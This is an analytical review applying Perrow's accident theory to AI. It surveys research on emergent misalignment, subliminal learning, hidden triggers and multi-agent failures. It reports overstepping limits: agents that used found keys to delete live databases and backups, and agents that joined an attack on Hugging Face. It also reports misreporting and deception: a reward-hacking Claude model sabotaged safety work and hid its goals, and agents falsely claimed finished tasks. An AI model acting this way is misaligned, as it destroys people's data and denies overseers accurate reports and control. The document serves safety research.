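In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model's answers vary, so a query it usually refuses may still have a small chance of producing, say, instructions for making chlorine gas. The researchers estimate this chance for every test query, then look at how the largest estimates grow as the number of queries increases.

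For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a chance of 10⁻⁸ of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁶. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a chance of 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻³·⁴, or roughly 1 in 2,400. Jones and colleagues fit a trend of this form to the ten highest values in the test. Statistical theory suggests that many distributions have tails of this shape, though not all do.

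They tried the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. These probabilities range over many powers of ten, and a developer mainly needs to know whether a harmful answer will appear at all, so a forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still be useful. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, although a model's answers may not match what it would do in practice.

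These tests covered at most about a thousandfold increase in queries, far short of the jump to billions. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model's refusals. The assumption that later use will resemble the tests is the one that failed for the rifles in Vietnam. The forecasts also require somebody to name a behavior in advance and recognize it in an answer, so they don't help with behavior that training produced but nobody thought to look for.

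## Can the behavior of trained neural networks be foreseen?

An analyst looking for unforeseen behavior usually starts from the design, as Michelson did when he worked out what a leak would do to a reactor. A neural network offers much less to start from. Engineers choose its architecture (how its units connect), its training data and an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. A training program then gradually adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody decides what any one of them is for.

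Most hazard analysis assumes that somebody knows what each part is supposed to do. In EPRI's trial of STPA, analysts could trace the pump's shutdown to rules a designer had written into its software. A language model has no such list of rules. Analysts can still treat the model as a single part and study the company around it, as Mylius did, but they then need another way to find out what the model might do.

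*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes systems by where their complexity comes from. The complexity of a gas or a crystal comes from many simple parts following the same rules, whereas that of a brain or a language model comes from outside. Learning adjusts each part separately to fit a complicated environment. Knowing a network's learning rule therefore reveals little about its behavior without the training data.

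### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The early debate was about abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. Three-digit addition became a standard example. According to Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

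Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that some of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If accuracy on each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, success on the whole task rises from 11% (0.80¹⁰) to 60% (0.95¹⁰). Researchers who record only whole-task success would see a jump and miss the modest improvement in each step.

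The addition scores fit this explanation well. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each one right or wrong independently, the scores correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. The middle model is about twice the size of the smallest, and the largest is more than 13 times the size of the middle one. Per-digit accuracy therefore rose less with each doubling in size between the two larger models than between the two smaller ones.

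Other jumps don't depend on the scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. An analyst who knew the task could still work out from the architecture where to expect the jump.

If a model becomes dangerous only once it can complete all ten steps, the danger does arrive quickly. Evaluators can use Schaeffer's argument to foresee it, provided they know which steps to measure.

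### How well can developers predict capabilities?

Developers can predict a model's loss fairly well. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and it falls along a smooth curve as models and their training data grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found this curve even in models with 4 million weights, which train in under an hour on one graphics processor. They had to tune the training settings thoroughly, because the curve was not visible when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size but was accurate when they tried 256. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate from the curve.

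A model's loss gives little indication of which tasks it can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it jumped, got worse in larger models, rose and fell, or followed no clear trend. The trend also depended on details of the setup, so performance on the same commonsense quiz rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The 39% figure applies to one set of models under the practices of the time, and Lourie and colleagues thought better techniques might improve on it.

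Models that reach the same loss on the same data tend to have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. Lourie and colleagues rely on this pattern to compare designs using little compute. The pattern is less useful for anticipating hazards, because a developer can learn which capabilities come with a given loss only from a model that has already reached it, and the first developer to reach that loss has no earlier model to examine.

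### Training on insecure code

Developers intend to make models more capable, but in 2025 researchers found a change in behavior that nobody had intended.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and their later work on it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model some extra training on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for help with code, which didn't mention security, with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. As intended, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

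The model's answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology. It advised a bored user to find and take expired medicine, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and the researchers counted coherent answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

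| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the extra training | 0% |
| GPT-4o trained on insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code | About 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini trained on insecure code | Almost none |
| GPT-3.5 trained on insecure code | Very few |

Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the same broad change, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues infer that the broad change depends on the intent an answer implies as well as its content.

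The 20% figure for GPT-4o is somewhat high because the researchers picked the eight questions that produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Even 6% would be alarming in a model that people use for ordinary advice.

### Had anyone predicted it?

Before publishing, the team tested whether experts would have expected the result. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, described the test in a post that Boing Boing (2025) reproduced. The team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. These researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. According to the supplementary notes to *Training large language models on narrow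 tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, its authors knew of no one who had predicted this type of behavior.

These ratings are better evidence than accident investigators usually have, because the experts gave them before they knew the outcome. But Evans calls the exercise a "little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and it measured how surprising the experts found a listed result, which is easier to judge than whether they would have thought of it unprompted.

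People had worried about AI systems hostile to humans long before 2025, so for the field as a whole, training on insecure code was a new path to a known hazard. But a company fine-tuning a coding assistant would probably have listed insecure code as a hazard, and not advice to hire a hitman. For that company, both the hazard and the path to it would have been new, which is a more serious failure of foresight than the one Perrow described at Three Mile Island.

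### How general is the effect?

Other researchers soon produced the effect with different data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports, and found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on similar subjects gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts outside their training subject.

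Insecure code has less consistent effects. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. In their experiments, models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill, so they call the misalignment an avoidable training artifact. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, because the model they followed kept improving at coding after misalignment began to show. The two groups studied different models, so both could be right, and a developer would have to test for the safe stopping point each time.

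Even small details of the data can mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover almost immediately when given a few good examples. Much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

In the most systematic comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% of answers to 60% counts as 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.565 in one model to 0.001 in another, with no clear relation to model size. The second model has an unusual architecture, and the extra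 training may have affected less of it. After nearly two years of research, nobody could reliably predict from a model's size how strongly it would react to such training.

### Explanations after the fact

The most popular explanation is that training changes the character the model plays. A language model learns from text by all sorts of people, and further training gets it to answer as a helpful assistant. An assistant that slips flaws into people's code but is kind and honest about everything else would be an odd character. Evans suggests that a generally malicious assistant fits the training examples more easily.

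Researchers have found some support for this inside the networks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, identified a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona". According to a summary by Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code strengthens this pattern, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that harmful training strengthened patterns linked to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play and weakened those linked to refusal and empathy, though most of the patterns that changed had no obvious connection to alignment.

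*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different account, in which narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had never had safety training. Domingues and colleagues think researchers can't yet decide between the accounts, since each is based on different models and data.

The idea of a character has a mixed record of predicting new behavior in models. Evans's group used it to design an experiment that trained a model on about 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler, such as his taste in music. No single fact identified him, and the data left out politics, but the model called itself Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. The same group was surprised, however, when a model it had trained to use 19th-century bird names began to answer as if it were living then, naming the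 electric telegraph as a recent invention. The effect occurs in some models and not others, and Evans says they are still trying to understand why.

### A preference passed on through numbers

A well-informed reader might have spotted a theme in the data from the bird and Hitler experiments. There is no obvious theme in the data used to show subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference such as a love of owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers that might be associated with owls and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. According to 80,000 Hours, the student then preferred owls about 60% of the time.

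The transfer worked when both models came from the same original model, but not, for example, from a GPT model to one of Meta's Llama models. Evans thinks this suggests that the numbers carry no hidden meaning about owls, because a Llama model would probably have picked that up too. He tentatively suggests that changing which animals a model favors also slightly changes how it continues a list of numbers, so a closely related model that learns to copy the numbers shifts in the same direction.

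*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The paper studies open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning, so it can't establish what caused the effect in the GPT models where Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably.

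An analyst who read every line of the training data would still miss such a transfer of traits between models. Developers could prevent much of it without reading any of the data, by not training a model on the output of a closely related model they don't trust. This is the kind of precaution Leveson recommends, because it works whatever trait the related model has. But developers could not know to take it until someone discovered that the relation between the models matters.

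### Surprises in real development

All these experiments used artificial data, so they might have little to do with how companies train models. Researchers at Anthropic tested this by training a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat and became misaligned in ways unrelated to code. When the researchers had it work on the code for a real safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work. When asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful.

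AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer even dangerous requests, to measure what their systems could do without safeguards. In 2026, it came to light that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models had malicious tendencies. According to Evans, the company had not intended this and had been using the models without knowing about these tendencies. The models weren't for the public, but Anthropic used them in developing its next models.

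Some remedies for misalignment conceal it. In one experiment, Evans's group trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a few fish and seafood recipes that contained an undisclosed poison. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Mixing in good data had confined the misalignment to topics connected with the sea. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that such remedies also make misaligned answers less common when a trigger, such as a maritime topic, is present.

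A tester who doesn't know the trigger could easily miss it. If one prompt in 10,000 mentions the sea, a random test of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including one.

### Forecasting misalignment before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a developer could predict such effects from the data before training. It has more than 5,000 test questions, and the task in each is to predict whether training a particular model on a particular data set will significantly increase one of 16 bad behaviors, such as flattering or deceiving users.

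One measure of the forecasters was how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the behavior increased than to one where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Leading AI models that read a sample of the data and answered directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so most were little better than chance.

A more structured method scored 0.80. An AI agent searches the data for corrupting patterns, and a second step rates how strongly they push a model toward each behavior. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the behavior has increased in past training runs and how often the model already shows it. Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones and on new data. This test reasonably approximates the problem a developer faces.

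The improvement is useful but modest. The structured method had a Brier score of 0.134, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Answering "22%" every time would score about 0.17, because the behavior increased in about 22% of the test cases. The researchers measured the behaviors with multiple-choice questions, and when they used the forecasts to clean up training data, it was unclear whether this helped in open conversations.

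Forecasters also had to know which behavior to ask about. Chen and colleagues leave unknown behaviors to future work, but they suggest a shortcut, since the strongest push toward any of the 16 behaviors predicted well how many of them would increase. A developer might therefore learn that a data set is dangerous without learning which behaviors it will cause.

### What "emergent" means here

People use "emergent" in several senses in these debates, and they have different consequences for foresight.

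| Who uses it | What it means | What follows for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bedau | A property that people can derive only by simulating the system | They can find out by running it |
| Wei and colleagues | An ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack | Extrapolating from smaller models fails |
| Krakauer and colleagues | A large-scale property with a simpler description that predicts the system's behavior | Prediction gets easier |

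Betley and colleagues follow Wei's usage of "emergent" and defend it as well established in their field. Krakauer and colleagues object that surprise, or a sudden rise in a score, isn't enough to make an ability emergent. They would use the term only if researchers had found a simpler description inside the network that accounts for the ability, much like the coarse-grainings that Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for in cellular automata.

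By that standard, emergent misalignment may deserve its name whether or not it was surprising. If a model's character is a real feature of the network, it could summarize many separate behaviors, and an analyst could ask what character a data set implies without listing every harmful answer.

Judging by Domingues and colleagues' figures, a single misalignment score is useful but incomplete, much like the reading on the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island. The share of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was a good guide to how much a model had changed overall. But it left about 40% of the variation in the eight behaviors unexplained, and 68% of the pairs of models with identical scores differed substantially in at least one behavior. On average, models trained on insecure code scored zero on those questions, even though discrimination had increased.

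### Is this a stronger barrier than Perrow's?

The accidents Perrow describes begin with failures, however small, but when GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, the training program worked and the model learned its task. The Mars Polar Lander was also lost although its parts worked as designed, but an engineer could have found that problem by comparing the software's requirements with the behavior of the legs. No written requirement linked code to advice about husbands, so engineers could not have found GPT-4o's problem in the same way. Experts who saw the result on a list still found it surprising, and subliminal learning shows that even reading all the training data may not be enough to foresee what a model will learn. This is strong evidence that analysts can miss the hazards in a trained network, not only the scenarios that lead to them.

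A developer can, however, copy a network exactly, ask the copy a million questions, and delete it, none of which is possible with a nuclear plant and its crew. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than a million answers in a single study. Researchers can also read every weight and change the internal patterns they find, although Evans says that methods for judging a network from the inside don't yet work very well. Running a copy leaves out nothing of the network itself, whereas a simulation of a plant usually leaves something out. Developers may therefore discover a behavior before release even if nobody could foresee it before training.

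Researchers have also been quick to turn surprises into tests. Less than two years after emergent misalignment was first reported, Domingues and colleagues had a standard set of 3,202 test items for it, and Chen and colleagues were forecasting it. By comparison, Babcock & Wilcox took 18 months just to pass on a warning about Davis-Besse.

However, these tests look for behaviors that have already surprised somebody, and Anthropic's helpful-only models were in use before anyone noticed their tendencies. The evidence supports a serious limit on what people can now predict before training, but not a limit in principle, since forecasts from the training data already do better than chance. After training, the main difficulty is coverage, because a test shows only how a model responds to the situations somebody tried. Most of the tests described here consist of questions put to one model at a time,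 so they don't cover what happens when many models act on one another's output.

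## Do systems of many AI agents meet the theory's conditions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's servers, that it can use without a person approving each use. When several agents share a task, one agent's output becomes another's input, and any agent may change services the others depend on. Whether such a system is complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense depends on how its builders connect the agents and how much the agents can do before somebody stops them.

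### Four agents on call

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to deal with breakdowns. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by Boris Tane to give most of this work to AI agents, which would call a person only when they got stuck. Hochstein likens this to automating a control system with the most complex software people have ever built.

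An online shop might run four such agents. One reads alerts, one makes repairs, one reviews the repairs, and one saves money by shutting down idle programs. They share a page of notes. The shop's database accepts up to 500 connections at a time. Twenty copies of the payment program hold 20 connections each and the login program holds 50, so 450 are in use.

One evening the database slows down, and payments slow down with it. The repair agent starts five more copies of the payment program, which usually helps. The new copies request another 100 connections, but the database has only 50 left, so it starts refusing connections, including some from the login program. The alert agent reports a second problem, and the repair agent starts more copies of the login program too. Meanwhile, copies waiting for the database look idle, so the money-saving agent shuts them down and the repair agent replaces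 them.

This is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense. Every agent has done its job, and nobody planned for two of them to undo each other's work. The shared notes can make this worse. If the repair agent writes that slow payments call for more copies, the reviewer may take this as established fact when it judges the next repair. It is also hard to list what one agent's message might cause another to do, because an agent may treat almost any sentence as an instruction, while an ordinary program that expects a temperature can't mistake it for an order.

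The coupling is tight because the database has only 50 spare connections and the agents are fast. If they act every 20 seconds, they will act 15 times in the five minutes an engineer might need to wake up and read the alerts. The worst the agents can do in that time depends on their permissions, since a password that lets an agent restart the database may also let it delete the database.

An engineer could still have foreseen the problem by multiplying the number of copies by the number of connections per copy. Limiting the payment program to 420 connections would also have kept the login program working, whatever the agents did.

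### Applying the theory to AI

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argued early on that AI systems met both of Perrow's conditions. Many were opaque even to their operators, and many worked in fast networks. Maas added that operators might learn little from near misses because they might not recognize them. He thought many uses of AI could be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power.

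Maas infers complexity from opacity too quickly. A program that scores defendants for a judge may be completely opaque, yet have effects only through the judge. He does treat such cases as exceptions, because courts act slowly enough for people to spot errors. His argument is more convincing for cyber conflict and high-speed trading, where rival systems react to each other and anyone who slows down may lose.

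*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how groups of agents can go wrong: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. It also lists seven risk factors. Two of them, network effects and destabilizing dynamics such as feedback loops, are close to Perrow's concerns. The paper noted that groups of advanced agents were still rare and often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses; that soon changed. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) cites a study which found that about 32,000 agents on a single social platform influenced one another and became polarized.

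Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, consider what regulators should do about harms they can't predict. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, which they think largely leaves out unpredictable cascades. They want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, to revise rules as systems change, and to accept incomplete evidence when harm could spread quickly. They argue that delay can multiply the damage, while extra safeguards often just add a cost. This argument makes sense for a faulty trading tool that thousands of firms use, but it is weaker for systems with few outside connections, which they themselves expect to be less dangerous.

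### Do different models make different mistakes?

The shop could use a different company's model for its reviewer, hoping the two would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson found that people who wrote programs separately often made mistakes in the same places. Language models may be more alike than those programmers were, because their training data overlap heavily.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

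| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it scored weaker models too high because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

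Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Some answers marked wrong may also be correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer marked wrong, and in six of them the error was in the test.

The shop also can't use these figures to estimate how often its reviewer will be wrong when the repair agent is, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. The comparison with people is rough, since an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction, and some sets of questions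 contain more surprises than others. Even so, a safety case that treats a second model as an independent check needs evidence of that independence.

Shared errors can also do harm when the models never communicate. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but no single employer could see how many suitable applicants all 20 had passed over.

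*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar. This combines two problems with different remedies. Similar agents are prone to common-cause failures. A greater variety of models might reduce those failures, but it does not reduce tight coupling in Perrow's sense.

### Simulations and staged tests

In simulations, groups of agents can fail even when each agent does what its designers intended. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers built in the conflict, the result does not show that such failures are impossible to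 foresee.

Their other experiment is closer to the slow spread of an error. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% per rewrite. An editor checking a single step might well accept that loss. Some of it may be harmless, because a humorous version of an article can reasonably leave out details.

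Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation of shared resources in which 15 models managed fish stocks, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, point out that agents can cause such outcomes by serving their own users competently. Better communication may not help. In an investment game in *CollabSim* (2026), agents discussed their plans and agreed to keep their money out of the group's fund because the private return was "too reliable to risk".

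*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) concludes that improving the individual models does little to prevent failures like these, and that designers should instead change which agents communicate, how varied they are, and how fast they interact. Those changes are sound advice, but the paper may be too pessimistic about improving the models, since a more capable driving model might have noticed that the other car was following a different rule.

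Many failures in groups of agents also have little to do with interaction. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Stoica and colleagues, 2025) sorted failures from seven software frameworks into 14 types, in three categories. Only one category covers agents working at cross-purposes, while the other two cover poor system design and poor checking of the work.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a more realistic test. For two weeks, 20 researchers worked with agents that had email accounts, chat, files and control of a computer, and some of the researchers tried to make them misbehave. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't. Such a report could mislead another agent much as the valve light misled the operators at Three Mile Island. The researchers selected 11 cases to describe,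 so the test doesn't show how common these problems are.

### What has happened in use

Most accidents that companies have had with agents in ordinary use are simpler. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS when it found a key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database, then deleted it and the backups.

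In July, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed the live database. In the Russian news report *"The Database Is Destroyed. I Am to Blame"*, Antipov (2026) blames unlimited permissions and says backups saved only part of the data. Later reports are less certain. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged loss of a developer's work, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to the production server.

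Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in finding many cases. We also can't tell from the count how often agents cause damage unless we know how many were in use.

The database deletions were very fast, but their cause was simple. Somebody had let an agent reach data that it didn't need to change. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits the deletions better than Perrow's. It uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea that an organization can come to accept an unsafe practice as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. The paper applies this idea to companies that develop AI, but the idea applies equally well to a customer who leaves a powerful access key unsecured.

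One event in 2026 looks more like an unplanned interaction among many agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 participants used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were undergoing evaluation at OpenAI, so this was neither a simulation nor ordinary use. Finding the board doesn't explain how so many agents came to use it.

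### Can engineers loosen the coupling?

Slack is much easier to add to software than to a reactor. *A Minimal Production Checklist for Multi-Agent Systems* (Trent, 2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, setting a time limit and a maximum number of handoffs between agents, and requiring approval for sensitive actions. Engineers can also let agents try changes in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm, or keep a way to reverse each change. If the shop allowed only one repair every ten minutes, its engineer would have time to read the alerts after the first repair.

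These measures work without anyone predicting the scenario, but each has limits. Nobody can reverse a leaked secret, and a backup is little use if the same agent can delete it. If agents proposed 2,000 changes a day, one person approving them over eight hours would have about 14 seconds for each. Maas warned that people in this position tend to trust the machine and may serve mainly to take the blame afterwards. A limit on handoffs could stop a repair halfway and leave the service in a state that no agent recognizes, which is the kind of side effect Perrow expected from safety devices. Engineers can look for such effects by injecting faults into a copy of the system.

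System-safety researchers reply that they already have methods for accidents caused by interactions. Kroll and colleagues reject the view that AI is so new that safety has to be reinvented for it, and Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already drawn seven lessons for AI from the field. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Perrow's theory to separate risks that follow a simple path from those that arise through interactions, and recommends STPA for the interactive risks.

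STPA would probably have found the shop's problem, because its standard list of causes includes conflicting commands from two controllers. STPA is harder to use where agents with different owners interact and nobody can draw the whole control structure.

### Which systems belong in the corner?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI has to describe the actual interactions. The placements below are therefore rough, and a design detail could change any of them.

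| System | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that answer separate questions, with no shared memory or tools | Linear | Loose |
| One agent with permission to delete a live database | Mostly linear | Tight |
| A team of coding agents in a sandbox, with human review before release | Complex | Loose |
| On-call agents that change shared live services | Complex | Tight |
| Rival trading or cyber defense agents | Complex | Tight |

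An AI agent that can delete a database belongs in the same quadrant of Perrow's chart as a dam. The loss may be sudden and hard to stop, but anyone who looks at the agent's permissions can see that it could happen.

An AI system with a limited role doesn't belong in the complex, tightly coupled corner just because it is used in a dangerous process. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes a design for liquid hydrogen fueling in which an AI system predicts whether escaped gas will become flammable within 200 seconds. Operators decide how to respond, and an automatic system shuts down the fueling if the gas reaches the limit. If the AI misses a leak, the operators lose their early warning, but the automatic system can still stop the fueling, provided it doesn't share faulty sensors with the AI.

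Agent systems can also change position on Perrow's chart of interaction and coupling much faster than the plants he studied. Rebuilding a reactor to change how tightly coupled it is takes years, but someone can give a sandboxed team of coding agents the password to the live servers in seconds. A safety case for such a team would have to list the permissions the agents are assumed to have, and would no longer apply once those permissions changed.
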